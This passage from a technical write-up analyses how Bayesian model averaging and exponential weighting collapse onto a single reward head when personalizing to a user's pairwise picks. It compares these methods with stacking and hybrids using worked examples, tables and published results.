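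The weights move to the closest component even if a mixture would reproduce the user's choices exactly, and more feedback doesn't correct this. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) points out that the influence of a prior fades as the sample grows, while the effect of a wrong model generally does not.

The effective number of components, 1 / Σ_k w_k², is a convenient measure of collapse. It equals K when all K weights are equal and 1 when one component has all the weight. HyRe's version, the exponential of the entropy, has the same two extremes but gives somewhat different values in between.

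### Two heads and ten disagreements

Suppose heads A and B disagree on a series of pairs, and each gives a probability of 0.8 to the option it ranks higher. The user agrees with head A on 55% of these pairs.

A mixture of the two heads fits this user, though neither head does alone. A system that averages the heads' probabilities should put a weight of 0.58 on head A, which gives the option head A scores higher a probability of 0.55. A system that averages their rewards should put a weight of 0.57 on head A, because the heads' margins of +1.39 and −1.39 then average to 0.20, the log-odds of 0.55.

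Exponential weighting gives very different weights. Under log loss at temperature 1, each pick in head A's favour multiplies the ratio of head A's weight to head B's by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each pick in head B's favour divides it by 4. The ratio therefore depends only on head A's lead, which is the number of picks in its favour minus the number in head B's. If the user sides with head A seven times out of ten, the lead is four, the ratio is 4⁴ = 256, and head A's weight is 256/257 = 0.996. Under 0–1 loss, each pick changes the ratio by a factor of e, so the same lead gives a ratio of e⁴ = 54.6 and a weight of 0.982.

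The effective number of heads falls from 2 to 1.01 under log loss and to 1.04 under 0–1 loss. The right weights would have kept it at about 1.96.

A split of 7–3 is not unusual for this user. The table gives the chance of each result after ten disagreements.

| Picks for head A and head B | Weight on head A, log loss | Weight on head A, 0–1 loss | Share of such users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–2 or more one-sided | at least 0.9998 | at least 0.9975 | 10% |
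| 7–3 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 17% |
| 6–4 | 0.941 | 0.881 | 24% |
| 5–5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 23% |
| 4–6 | 0.059 | 0.119 | 16% |
| 3–7 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 7% |
| 2–8 or more one-sided | at most 0.0002 | at most 0.0025 | 3% |

Under either loss, a head gets more than 95% of the weight once it leads by four comparisons. About 37% of these users therefore end up with more than 95% on one head, and for about 10% of the whole group that head is B, the worse match. A user with no preference, who sides with each head half the time, has a 34% chance of the same apparent certainty, so the weights barely distinguish a slight preference from none.

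The calculation would be sound if the user's choices followed one head's probabilities exactly. A user who followed head A's would side with it in 80% of disagreements. After ten disagreements, 88% of such users would have over 95% of the weight on one head, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 would have that much on the wrong head.

Learning also makes the predictions worse. With equal weights, the system gives each response a probability of 0.50, and its expected log loss on a disagreement is 0.693. The best possible mixture has an expected loss of 0.688, so learning could reduce the loss by only 0.005. Instead, after ten disagreements, the averaged reward's expected loss rises to about 0.83 under log-loss weights. In the limit, all the weight is on head A and the expected loss is 0.85, because the system assigns a probability of 80% to responses that the user picks 55% of the time.

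Accuracy at picking the winner improves from 50% to about 51% after ten disagreements, with an upper limit of 55%. In this example, the overstated certainty would not hurt a system that only ranks two responses, but it would hurt one that uses its probabilities, for instance to decide when to ask the user another question.

More feedback reduces the errors slowly. The figures below hold for both losses.

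| Disagreements seen | Over 95% on head A | Over 95% on head B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 10% |
| 20 | 41% | 13% |
| 50 | 61% | 13% |
| 100 | 76% | 10% |
| 400 | 97% | 2% |

As the number of disagreements grows from 10 to 100, the share of users with a confident weight on the wrong head rises and then comes back down, ending no lower than it started. Few people will ever give a system 100 comparisons, and the heads will disagree on only some of the comparisons they do give.

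A weight near 1 does not show whether the winning head fits the user. If the user sides with head A in 55 of 100 disagreements, the ratio of the log-loss weights is 4¹⁰, and head A's weight is 0.999999. But head A predicts that the user will side with it about 80 times, with a standard deviation of 4. The observed 55 is more than six standard deviations below that, so the data rule out head A, and they rule out head B even more firmly.

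*Stochastic Bayes factors* (2026) proposes a way to detect such cases. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to all the data, which here is the ratio of the weights. The method compares the observed Bayes factor with the range of values it would take if each model were true, and allows for areas of indecision where the evidence favours neither. In the example, the observed ratio of 4¹⁰ is large, but far smaller than the 4⁶⁰ that head A would typically have produced if it were true.

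The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses this problem in a 2024 blog post on overconfident model probabilities. A reader remarked that it seems paradoxical to calculate the probability that one model is correct when everyone knows that none is. Gelman agreed and wrote that he is "almost never interested in Pr(model | data)", though flawed models may still be worth averaging for their predictions.

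### Minka's three circles

In the two-head example, the collapse damages the probabilities but leaves the ranking mostly intact. *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) gives a small example of how the collapse can damage the ranking too.

Three circles overlap on a plane. A point belongs to the class "o" if it is inside at least two of them, and to the class "x" otherwise. Each circle is also a hypothesis that labels every point inside it "o". An equal vote among the three is always right. But the circles are not quite symmetrical, and the top one matches the labels slightly better than the others. As training examples accumulate, BMA shifts its weight towards that circle, so its accuracy on new points falls.

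Minka was replying to Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist who had found that BMA did worse than the other ways of combining models he tested, and had suggested that it might be flawed. Minka answered that BMA correctly does what it is meant to do, which is "soft model selection". The weights stay spread out only because of "a statistical inability to distinguish the hypothesis based on limited data".

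The same thing can happen to reward heads. Suppose three heads each misrank a different tenth of all pairs, and all their margins are the same size. At most one head is wrong on any pair, so the equally weighted reward ranks every pair correctly. Under HyRe's update with 0–1 loss and temperature 1, a head with one fewer mistake than each of the others gets about 58% of the weight or more. This is more than half, so its margin outweighs the other two combined. The averaged reward then ranks every pair as that head alone would, and accuracy drops from 100% to 90%.

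After ten comparisons, one of the three heads has such a lead about 55% of the time, which lowers average accuracy to 94.5%. With more comparisons, ties for the lead become rarer and average accuracy falls toward 90%. The effective number of heads is a poor indicator of this problem, because it is still about 2.4 when one head leads by a single mistake.

This example is deliberately awkward. Real heads often share their errors, and then voting has less advantage over a single head. HyRe's measured accuracy mostly rose with feedback, which suggests that some heads in its ensemble were better than the rest for a given task. Still, the example shows that a rule can make the combined reward worse by correctly learning which head is best.

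### A target no higher than the best component

Besides the log(K) ceiling on how far BMA's total log loss can exceed that of the best component, Waxman and colleagues derive a floor. For a system that averages probabilities and starts from uniform weights,

total loss of BMA − total loss of the best component = log(final weight of the best component / its starting weight).

The best component's final weight is always at least its starting weight, so the right-hand side is never negative. BMA's total log loss is therefore never lower than the best single component's.

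The equation follows from how BMA makes predictions. The product of the probabilities it gave to the user's successive picks is the average of exp(−L_k) over all K components. This average is at most its largest term, which belongs to the best component, and at least 1/K times that term. Taking logarithms gives the lower and upper bounds.

In the two-head example, suppose the user sides with head A in 55 of 100 disagreements. Head A's total loss is 84.7, and BMA's is 85.4, which is log 2 higher and within its guarantee. Keeping the weights equal throughout gives a total loss of 69.3, about 16 lower than BMA's, and the best fixed mixture gives 68.8. The gap between BMA and equal weights grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, so no constant can bound it.

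Waxman and colleagues trace the collapse to a linear term that also appears in MiCRo's objective, the weighted average of the components' separate losses. BMA is designed to reduce that average, so the weights collapse when the algorithm works as intended.

Their experiments include a case close to a reward ensemble. They trained five neural networks to recognize handwritten digits, using the same design but different random starting points, and combined them as new images arrived. BMA collapsed onto one network, although the best fixed weights in hindsight were more balanced. In a simulation with 15 regression models that each used one of 15 relevant variables, BMA again collapsed onto one model and predicted much worse than methods that kept a mixture. When the candidates included the true model, collapse was the right outcome and BMA did well.

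Collapse did not always make forecasts much worse. With 100 models forecasting stock market returns, BMA's median score was 3.44, against 3.46 for the best methods that learn a mixture. The loss depends on how much a mixture could have helped, and mixing similar models helps little.

A system that stores the weights and multiplies them after each comparison may also round a small weight down to zero, and later comparisons then can't restore that component. Storing the cumulative losses and recalculating the weights from them each time avoids this purely numerical problem.

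### Certainty from chance

For a user with ten comparisons, chance variation matters more than the long-run limit. In the two-head example, each disagreement moves the log ratio by 1.39 in one direction or the other, with an average movement of 0.139 in favour of head A. After n disagreements, the expected log ratio is 0.139n and its standard deviation is about 1.38√n. At n = 10 these are 1.4 and 4.4. A head passes 95% of the weight when the log ratio reaches 2.9 in its favour, which is well within the chance variation. The expected log ratio doesn't reach the standard deviation until about 100 disagreements.

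Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, work out what happens when there is no systematic part. They came to the question from evolutionary biology, where Bayesian methods often give near-certain support to family trees of species that other analyses contradict. Their simplest example is a fair coin with two wrong models, which give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6. The models are equally wrong, so we might expect a sensible method to keep them at about 50% each.

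As tosses accumulate, the probability usually concentrates on one of the two models. After 1,000 tosses, one model has a probability above 99% in about 73% of datasets. After a million tosses, this happens in over 99% of datasets. Chance determines which model is favored, with each equally likely. The log ratio of their probabilities is a random walk, so its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses. The range of log ratios that count as undecided stays the same width, so the walk is increasingly likely to be outside it.

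Even when one model is slightly better, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable", as Yang and Zhu put it. They changed the first model from 0.4 to 0.42, which made it the less wrong of the two, so its posterior probability would approach 1 with enough tosses. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse model still had a posterior probability over 99% in 14.8% of datasets. The chance of such strong support for the worse model was above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

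The extreme behaviour occurs only when the models are about equally wrong and make different predictions. With models of 0.4 and 0.42, which are both wrong in the same direction, the weight goes to the better one without this problem. Identical models also avoid it, because their weights never separate. Two reward heads on either side of a user who wants some of each generally meet both conditions.

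Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, turn this into a general formula. They define the effect size, η, as the log ratio's expected value after n observations divided by its standard deviation. Their theorem covers large samples in which η has settled at a moderate value, so that there are enough data to make the weights extreme but not enough to favor the better model reliably. The better model then has nearly all the weight with probability Φ(η), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and otherwise has almost none.

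When the effect size η is 0, either model is equally likely to be favored. At η = 2, which usually indicates quite strong evidence, the wrong model still gets nearly all the weight in about one dataset in 50. In the two-head example, η is 0.1√n, where n is the number of disagreements, so reaching η = 2 requires about 400 disagreements.

Minka notes that BMA will eventually choose a hypothesis with a 19.99% error rate over one with 20%, but the weight can concentrate on one hypothesis long before that choice is reliable. Suppose the two hypotheses make their errors independently and each gives a probability of 0.8 to its own answer. After about 40 examples, one of them has over 95% of the weight in half of all datasets, but η takes about 130 million examples to reach 2.

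Huggins and Miller's theorem for more than two models has the same form. One model takes nearly all the weight, and which one depends on the particular dataset. If all K models are equally good and their losses vary and correlate in the same way, each takes nearly all the weight in 1/K of datasets. Huggins and Miller recommend averaging the weights over resampled versions of the data, which makes the result more stable.

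Earlier work cited in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth, 2024) found the same overconfidence in weights calculated exactly, so this instability need not come from approximations in the computation. In the paper's own experiments, equal weights sometimes predicted better than the Bayesian model averaging (BMA) weights and sometimes did very badly.

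### Two published cases and three causes

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for the problem in published research. One of their cases is Smets–Wouters, a model of seven economic time series that is the starting point for much of the modelling at central banks. Its creators compared the base version with eight variants that fixed certain parameters. One variant had a posterior probability of 0.99 and the base version 0.01.

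Oelrich and colleagues then built 1,000 artificial datasets using a block bootstrap, which draws blocks of the original time series at random with replacement, and repeated the comparison on each. Some model passed 0.99 in only 35% of these datasets, and the winners were spread over five models. A slightly different sample could therefore have favoured another model, even though a probability of 0.99 should mean that the question is nearly settled. The model's creators don't seem to have believed the figure either, since they kept using the base version without comment.

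The other case is a brain-imaging study of where speech sounds enter a network of three brain regions. The published analysis gave one region a probability of 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 people in the study, a noticeable share of the resamples conclusively supported a different region.

To find the causes, they derived the variance of the log Bayes factor between two linear regression models. Both models assume the same known noise variance σ², and the true noise variance is σ*². The result is

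Var(log B₁₂) = (σ*²/σ²) · ‖μ̂₁ − μ̂₂‖²/σ² + ½ (σ*²/σ²)² · ‖H₁ − H₂‖².

Here μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ are the predictions of the two models when each approximates the truth as well as it can. H₁ and H₂ are the matrices that turn the observed outcomes into each model's fitted values, and the squared distance between them measures the flexibility that the models do not share. The variance is therefore large under three conditions:

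- the models approximate the truth in very different ways;
- the models have many adjustable parameters that they don't share;
- the real data vary more than the models assume.

The formula does not include either model's distance from the truth, so two bad models that make similar predictions give a stable comparison. Misspecification still raises the risk indirectly, because bad models can differ more from each other than good ones can.

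The formula also bears on the common advice to choose candidates that differ widely so that they cover the range of possibilities. Oelrich and colleagues consider this sensible if the analyst can fill in the space between the candidates. With only a few widely spaced models, the posterior probabilities are likely to be overconfident. A continuous family has close neighbours around every model, which helps explain why statisticians tend to trust Bayesian inference more for continuous parameters than for lists of models. Gelman calls the relation between the continuous and discrete cases an open problem, since one can always place a list inside a continuous family or divide a continuous family into a list.

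### The variance for reward heads

Reward heads are simpler than regression models in one respect, because they have no parameters to fit to the user's picks. This removes the part of the variance that comes from flexibility the models don't share.

Fixed heads also avoid a well-known weakness of BMA. When a model has free parameters, its weight depends on the prior for those parameters, even where the prior hardly affects the model's predictions. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to a scale of 100 barely changes the estimate but divides the model's posterior probability by about 10. A fixed head has no free parameters, so its probability for a set of picks doesn't depend on a prior of this kind.

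The rest of the result carries over, and under the Bradley–Terry model the formula is short. Suppose the user picks the first response of a pair with probability q, and two heads have margins m₁ and m₂ on that pair. The log ratio changes by one amount if the user picks the first response and by another if the user picks the second, and the two amounts differ by exactly m₁ − m₂. The variance from one comparison is therefore

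q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₂)².

If the pairs are fixed and the picks are independent, the variances add. Dividing the loss by a temperature τ divides the total variance by τ².

The term (m₁ − m₂)² serves as the distance between the two models' predictions. In the two-head example, the margins differ by 2.77 and the variance is 1.90 per disagreement. If each head had given its higher-scoring option a probability of only 0.6, the margins would differ by 0.81, and a 7–3 split would put a weight of 0.84 on head A instead of 0.996.

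The term q(1 − q) is the variance of the user's choice, which is highest when the user is undecided. Each head in the example predicts a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, but the user's is 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25, about 1.5 times as large. The example therefore meets the condition that the data vary more than the models predict. The weights will be less reliable for people who choose less consistently than the heads predict, and this can't be detected from the heads' probabilities.

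Larger margins make the collapse much faster. In the earlier example with three responses, the two components' margins differ by 6 on two of the pairs. If a user who weighs both components equally compares each of those pairs five times, the components finish with equal weights under log loss 28% of the time. In the other 72% of cases, one component gets at least 99.75% of the weight.

HyRe's 0–1 loss makes this collapse less likely. At temperature 1, it treats every head as having a margin of +1 or −1, so two heads' margins differ by at most 2. The same user then has a 28% chance of ending up with over 95% of the weight on one component, compared with 72% under log loss.

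Reward heads that differ widely have a larger convex hull, so more users have a mixture that fits them. But the same differences in margin increase the variance of the log ratio. MiCRo's specialized heads and an ensemble of near-copies are at opposite ends of this trade-off. An efficient questionnaire might choose pairs on which the heads disagree most, which also increases the variance from each answer. These answers carry more information, but exponential weighting uses all of it to decide between single heads.

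The formula assumes that the picks are independent. If a user makes several comparisons in one sitting, about one subject or in one mood, the picks may lean the same way. The variance is then larger than the formula gives, and ten comparisons provide less evidence than ten independent ones would.

### Counting heads and counting opinions

HyRe still had an effective number of 43 heads out of 100 after twenty examples. This is partly because its loss counts only right-or-wrong verdicts, so after twenty of them many heads have made the same number of mistakes and get the same weight. The heads also share one large network and the same training data, so they agree on most pairs and their losses separate slowly. The result therefore doesn't prove that HyRe avoids collapse.

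The effective number counts heads separately even when they always agree. Suppose an ensemble contains nine copies of head A and one head B, and the user agrees with A in five of ten comparisons and with B in the other five. Every head has a weight of 0.1, so the effective number is 10, its maximum. Yet the copies of A together have 90% of the weight, even though the user shows no preference between A and B.

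Yao and colleagues tested how duplicate candidates affect BMA. The data came from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a variance of 1, and the eight candidates were normal distributions with the same variance and means of 1 to 8. With 15 observations, the researchers kept adding copies of the candidate with a mean of 4, which is not the closest to the true mean. Each copy added prior probability to the same prediction, so BMA gave that prediction more and more weight, and BMA's predictions got worse.

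Uniform starting weights favor opinions that more reward heads share. With only a few comparisons, the make-up of the ensemble can matter as much as the user's picks. If 90 of 100 heads share one view, that view starts with a weight ratio of 9 to 1, and under HyRe's default settings the other view overtakes it only with a lead of three picks. Grouping the heads that rank pairs the same way, then applying the formula to the groups' total weights, would give a more informative count.

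## Stacking: choosing weights for the best combined prediction

Stacking chooses the weights whose combined prediction scores best, whereas exponential weighting scores each component separately before mixing them. David Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992 and Leo Breiman developed it in 1996, both for predictions of a single number. Yao and colleagues extended it to predicted probabilities, such as those from a model of a user's picks.

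### The log of a sum and the sum of logs

Let p_k(y_i) be the probability that component k gave to the user's i-th pick. Stacking with the log score chooses the weights, non-negative and summing to one, that maximize

Σ_i log Σ_k w_k p_k(y_i).

The inner sum is the probability that the mixture gave to the pick, so this is the mixture's own log score. For Bayesian model averaging (BMA), Waxman and colleagues derive a different target:

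Σ_i Σ_k w_k log p_k(y_i).

The second formula differs from the first only in having the logarithm inside the sum over components. Suppose one component gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to a user's two picks, and another gives 0.1 and 0.9. The second formula equals −2.41 for every choice of weights. The first also equals −2.41 when one component has all the weight, but it rises to −1.39 at equal weights, because the mixture then gives each pick a probability of 0.5.

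This linear target drives BMA to put all the weight on one component. Stacking's target is concave, and its maximum can be at any combination of weights, including all the weight on one component if that component is best. As the user makes more picks, the stacking weights approach those of the mixture closest to the user in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Stacking also differs from BMA in assuming that the user redraws a component before each pick, with the weights as probabilities. When the components are fixed, stacking gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of those probabilities. Yao and colleagues note that in their simplest example, stacking is almost the same as fitting a mixture model without a prior.

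Yao and colleagues prefer the log score partly because it is strictly proper, which means the true probabilities have a better expected score than any others. Counting mistakes would not work as well. If a user sides with head A in seven of ten comparisons and with head B in the other three, and the two heads have equal margins, every weight on head A above 0.5 produces the same three mistakes.

A system that averages rewards can use the same idea by putting the weights inside the logistic function σ and maximizing Σ_i log σ(Σ_k w_k m_ik), where m_ik is component k's margin in favour of the i-th pick. This objective also scores the combination rather than each component separately.

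### Why frozen heads don't need leave-one-out prediction

Analysts usually fit the candidate models to the same data they use to choose the weights. A flexible model can then score well on an observation partly because it was fitted to that observation. To correct for this, Yao and colleagues use leave-one-out prediction, which scores each model on observation i by the probability the model gives that observation when fitted to all the others.

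Exact leave-one-out cross-validation requires refitting every model once per observation. Yao and colleagues instead approximate the result from a single fit of each model, and refit only when a diagnostic indicates that the approximation is unreliable. They found the approximation poor when there were fewer than five observations per model parameter.

Reward heads don't need a separate leave-one-out calculation if developers trained them on other people's comparisons and then froze them. Such a head gives a pick the same probability whatever else the user has picked, so its leave-one-out prediction is its ordinary prediction. *BayesBlend* (2024), which presents software for combining Bayesian models, describes the same separation of data in older ensemble methods, which train the models on one dataset and set the weights on another.

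Because the user's picks set the stacking weights, the mixture's score on those picks is too optimistic, even though the heads were not trained on them. A fair test needs further picks from the same user.

### Stacking two heads

In the two-head example, the heads disagree on every pair and each gives a probability of 0.8 to its own option. A weight of w on head A gives head A's option a probability of 0.2 + 0.6w. If the user has sided with head A in a fraction f of the comparisons, the log score is highest when this probability equals f, so

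w = (f − 0.2) / 0.6,

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. A 7–3 split gives a weight of 0.83, where exponential weighting under log loss gives 0.996. For the user who sides with head A 55% of the time, the weight settles at 0.58 in the long run, which is correct. For a system that averages rewards, the corresponding weights are 0.81 and 0.57.

| Picks for head A and head B | Exponential weighting, log loss | Stacking | Share of such users |
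|---|---|---|---|
| 8–2 or more one-sided | at least 0.9998 | 1 | 10% |
| 7–3 | 0.996 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 6–4 | 0.941 | 0.67 | 24% |
| 5–5 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 23% |
| 4–6 | 0.059 | 0.33 | 16% |
| 3–7 | 0.004 | 0.17 | 7% |
| 2–8 or more one-sided | at most 0.0002 | 0 | 3% |

Stacking is much less extreme in the middle of the table, but after ten disagreements it still puts all the weight on one head for about 13% of these users, including about 3% for whom that head is B. Both methods put more than half the weight on the same head in every row, so they predict the same winners, with about 51% accuracy, and differ only in the probabilities they assign.

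The next table gives the expected log loss on a new disagreement, after ten disagreements, for three kinds of user. All columns average probabilities.

| How often the user sides with head A | Equal weights | Exponential weighting | Stacking | Best possible mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (head A fits exactly) | 0.693 | 0.510 | 0.521 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 0.693 | 0.663 | 0.645 | 0.611 |
| 55% | 0.693 | 0.824 | 0.740 | 0.688 |

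When head A fits the user exactly, exponential weighting is better than stacking by only 0.011. Stacking is better by 0.018 for the 70% user and by 0.084 for the 55% user. A developer who doesn't know which kind of user they have therefore risks little by choosing stacking over exponential weighting. For the 55% user, however, equal weights are better than both.

### Clarke's triangle

Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, similarly varied where the true model lay relative to the candidate models. The candidates were three regression models that each used three explanatory variables and shared none, so Clarke pictured them as the corners of a triangle. He generated data sets of 100 observations from each of four true models and measured the squared error of the estimated coefficients.

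| Scenario | Variables in the true model | BMA | Stacking | Single most probable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The three in the first model | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| B | Two from the first model and one from each of the others | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| C | Two from the first, one from the second, one from none | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| D | Two from the first, two from none | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

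BMA had the lower error when a candidate was exactly right (A) and when half of the true variables were missing from all the candidates (D). Stacking did better when the truth combined parts of several candidates, even if one variable was missing altogether. Clarke attributes the result in D to the two missing variables behaving like extra noise, which BMA handles well. Where BMA did better, its error was lower by only 0.013 and 0.03, while stacking's advantages were 0.11 and 0.18.

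Small errors in the candidates could reverse the order of the methods. In another experiment, the true outcome was the sum of three variables, and one candidate had exactly this form. BMA had the lowest error of all the methods, 0.043, compared with 0.412 for a crude version of stacking that sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest. Clarke then raised one variable to the power 0.8 and another to the power 1.2. BMA's error rose to 6.25, compared with 6.03 for stacking with weights optimized under the usual constraints and 4.53 for the crude version.

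When the list of candidates was richer, the choice of method mattered less. Clarke gave both methods every subset of four variables and added to the truth a term that no candidate contained. With a square-root term, the crude version's error was 2.44 times BMA's when the extra term was smallest and 0.71 times BMA's when it was largest. The properly constrained version's error stayed much closer to BMA's, at 1.22 times for the smallest terms and 1.00 times for the largest. The weights on reward heads resemble this constrained version, so the largest gains in Clarke's tables may not carry over to them.

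Some of those gains came from dropping the constraints. On a list of simple models, the error was 1.61 for BMA, 1.03 for constrained stacking, and 0.56 for stacking with unrestricted weights. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (Le and Clarke, 2016) gives a simple example of why. If the outcome is the sum of two unrelated variables that matter equally, and each model uses one of them, weights that must sum to one give each model a half, so the combined prediction is half the size it should be. The same constraint on reward heads can make the margins too small for a user who cares strongly about two separate things.

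### Evidence from larger samples

Clarke measured errors in regression coefficients, while Yao and colleagues used the log score, which is closer to measuring how well a method predicts picks. In their simulation, no mixture of the eight normal distributions exactly reproduced the true distribution, but stacking scored higher than BMA at every sample size except the smallest. Adding copies of a candidate made BMA's predictions worse but did not affect stacking's. So in the earlier ensemble of nine copies of head A and one head B, stacking would give the nine copies a total weight of 0.5 instead of 0.9 for a user with a 5–5 split.

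Their second simulation used 15 variables that each had a weak effect, with between 5 and 200 observations. When each of the 15 models contained only one variable, so that none was true, stacking outperformed the six other methods, apparently even in small samples. When the models were nested and the largest was true, stacking found the true model in large samples but was unstable in extremely small ones. BMA also did badly in extremely small samples, because it is sensitive to the priors on the models' parameters.

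Two theoretical results support stacking in large samples. Le and Clarke prove that, as data accumulate, the stacking weights minimize the expected loss on a future observation under the analyst's own posterior beliefs. Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024), in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, take the expectation over the process that actually generated the data. They show that, for linear regression and squared error, the ratio of stacking's loss to the lowest loss any weights could achieve approaches 1.

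Zulj and colleagues also ran simulations with 50 and 100 observations, in which the candidate models used only 14 of 1,000 relevant variables. Stacking did at least as well as the single model with the lowest cross-validation error, and its advantage was greatest with fewer observations and noisier data. That is encouraging for small samples, but they did not compare stacking with equal weights.

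### Online stacking as portfolio selection

A personalization system receives picks one at a time and can update its weights after each one. Waxman and colleagues show that stacking in this setting is mathematically the same as a well-studied investment problem. Each component is a stock, the weights are the fractions of wealth invested in each stock, and the probability a component gave to the latest pick is that stock's growth factor for the day. Final wealth is the product of the mixture's probabilities for all the picks, so maximizing its logarithm is the stacking objective.

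Fixed weights correspond to an investor who trades every day to keep the same fraction of wealth in each stock, while BMA corresponds to one who buys equal amounts at the start and never trades again. The wealth of the investor who never trades eventually sits almost entirely in the stock that has grown most, just as BMA's weight collapses onto one candidate reward.

Of the algorithms that Waxman and colleagues borrow from this literature, the simplest is exponentiated gradient. Let p̄ be the probability that the current mixture gave to the latest pick. The two updates, before rescaling the weights to sum to one, are

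- BMA: multiply w_k by p_k / p̄
- exponentiated gradient: multiply w_k by exp(η p_k / p̄), where η is the learning rate.

Under BMA, a component's multiplier depends only on its own probability, since dividing by p̄ affects all components equally. In exponentiated gradient, p̄ is inside the exponential, so a good prediction adds more to a component's weight when the rest of the mixture predicted badly. A component that predicts well mainly on the picks that others get wrong can therefore keep its weight.

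Waxman and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 by default. They tested several algorithms on the 15-variable problem, using 1,000 observations to set up the models and 5,000 to learn the weights. The stacking algorithms did far better than BMA when every model used one variable, and nearly as well as BMA when one model was true. In both cases, the stacking algorithms' final weights were close to the best fixed weights in hindsight.

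On the handwritten digits, exponentiated gradient had an average log score of −0.850 over 2,000 images, compared with −0.932 for BMA and −0.843 for the best fixed weights. With eight models of stock market returns, exponentiated gradient scored 3.249 and BMA scored 3.040. With 100 models, the two scored almost the same, and Soft-Bayes, a stacking algorithm with guarantees that hold under weaker assumptions, scored 3.31, below BMA's 3.44. Waxman and colleagues attribute Soft-Bayes's low score to having little data for so many models, though there were about 1,000 forecasts.

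The learning rate matters more when there is little data. On the digits, a rate of 1 gave a score of −1.012, worse than BMA. But in the two-head example, the default rate of 0.01 is so slow that ten picks split 7–3 move head A's weight only from 0.50 to 0.51. For the 55% user, the weight would need about 280 disagreements to cover 63% of the distance to its correct value.

### Ten picks instead of thousands

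With very little data, stacking can be even more extreme than exponential weighting. After one disagreement between the two heads, f is either 0 or 1, so stacking gives all the weight to the head that agreed with the user, while exponential weighting gives it 0.8. For the 55% user, the expected loss on the next disagreement is 0.91 with stacking, 0.76 with exponential weighting, and 0.69 with equal weights. By the third disagreement, stacking is slightly better than exponential weighting.

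Equal weights remain better than stacking for much longer. In large samples, fitting one weight freely adds about 1/(2n) to the expected loss, where n is the number of comparisons. For the 55% user, the best mixture is only 0.005 better than equal weights, so stacking beats equal weights only after about 100 disagreements. For the 70% user, it does so by ten. With K heads, fitting the weights can add up to about (K − 1)/(2n) to the expected loss per comparison, which is 0.1 for five heads and 20 comparisons.

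Stacking can also leave most of a large ensemble unused. With 100 heads and ten picks, there is always a best-scoring set of weights that gives at least 90 heads a weight of zero. Each mixture produces ten probabilities, one per pick, and the best-scoring combination lies on the boundary of what the heads can produce, where mixing at most ten heads is enough to reach any point. After a single pick, all the weight goes to the head that gave that pick the highest probability, which may just be the head with the largest margins. With so few heads in use, stacking would lose most of the benefit of averaging out the heads' errors, while HyRe's default settings largely keep that benefit.

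For example, with the three heads that each misrank a different tenth of all pairs, stacking's long-run weights are one third each, which rank every pair correctly. But after ten comparisons, there is a 49% chance that exactly one head has ranked them all correctly. Stacking then gives that head all the weight, and accuracy falls to 90%, as it does under exponential weighting.

The theoretical guarantees have the same limitation. Stacking algorithms try to match the best fixed mixture, which is harder than matching the best single component. The bound on their total excess loss grows with the number of picks T, in proportion to log T or √T depending on the algorithm and its assumptions, while BMA's bound stays at log K. The average excess per pick shrinks towards zero over thousands of picks, but this guarantees little about the first ten.

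Waxman and colleagues' experiments also provide little evidence about stacking with only a few data points. Their plots of the log score leave out the first 100 samples, or the first 250 in the experiments with changing conditions, to make the curves easier to read. Yao and colleagues' only example with yes-or-no choices has 3,020 of them, about whether households in Bangladesh switched wells.

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, come closer to the right scale. They used a language model to write candidate statistical models from a problem description. The three tasks were to predict losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires in American counties. For each task, they generated 250 candidates and kept the programs that ran correctly. They used 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. Their objective is the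 stacking score with a penalty for moving away from the BMA weights.

| Task | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | BMA test score | Stacking test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

The effective number of models rose from about 1 to between 1.6 and 1.9, but predictions did not improve. On the hurricane task, stacking gave almost no weight to the model that BMA had chosen, yet the two methods' scores were nearly the same. Some candidates probably made such similar predictions that the split of weight between them hardly mattered. Ten test counties are also too few to detect a small gain. Bhide and colleagues value the spread because they think it better represents uncertainty about which model to use, but acknowledge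 that their experiments don't establish that it matches the true uncertainty. Spread-out weights in a personalization system are therefore not evidence of better predictions.

### Combining BMA and stacking

A system can run both BMA and online stacking and use the user's picks to choose between them. Waxman and colleagues' hybrid builds one mixture with BMA weights and another with online stacking weights. A second layer of BMA then treats the two mixtures as components, each with a starting weight of one half.

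If the two methods have total losses of L_B and L_S, the hybrid's total loss is

−log(½ e^(−L_B) + ½ e^(−L_S)).

The hybrid's loss is never more than log 2 above the smaller loss of the two methods it combines. BMA's loss is within log K of the best component's, so the hybrid's is within log K + log 2. For 100 heads, this raises the limit on the gap from 4.6 to 5.3. The extra log 2, or 0.69, is the loss from giving a single pick a probability of 50%.

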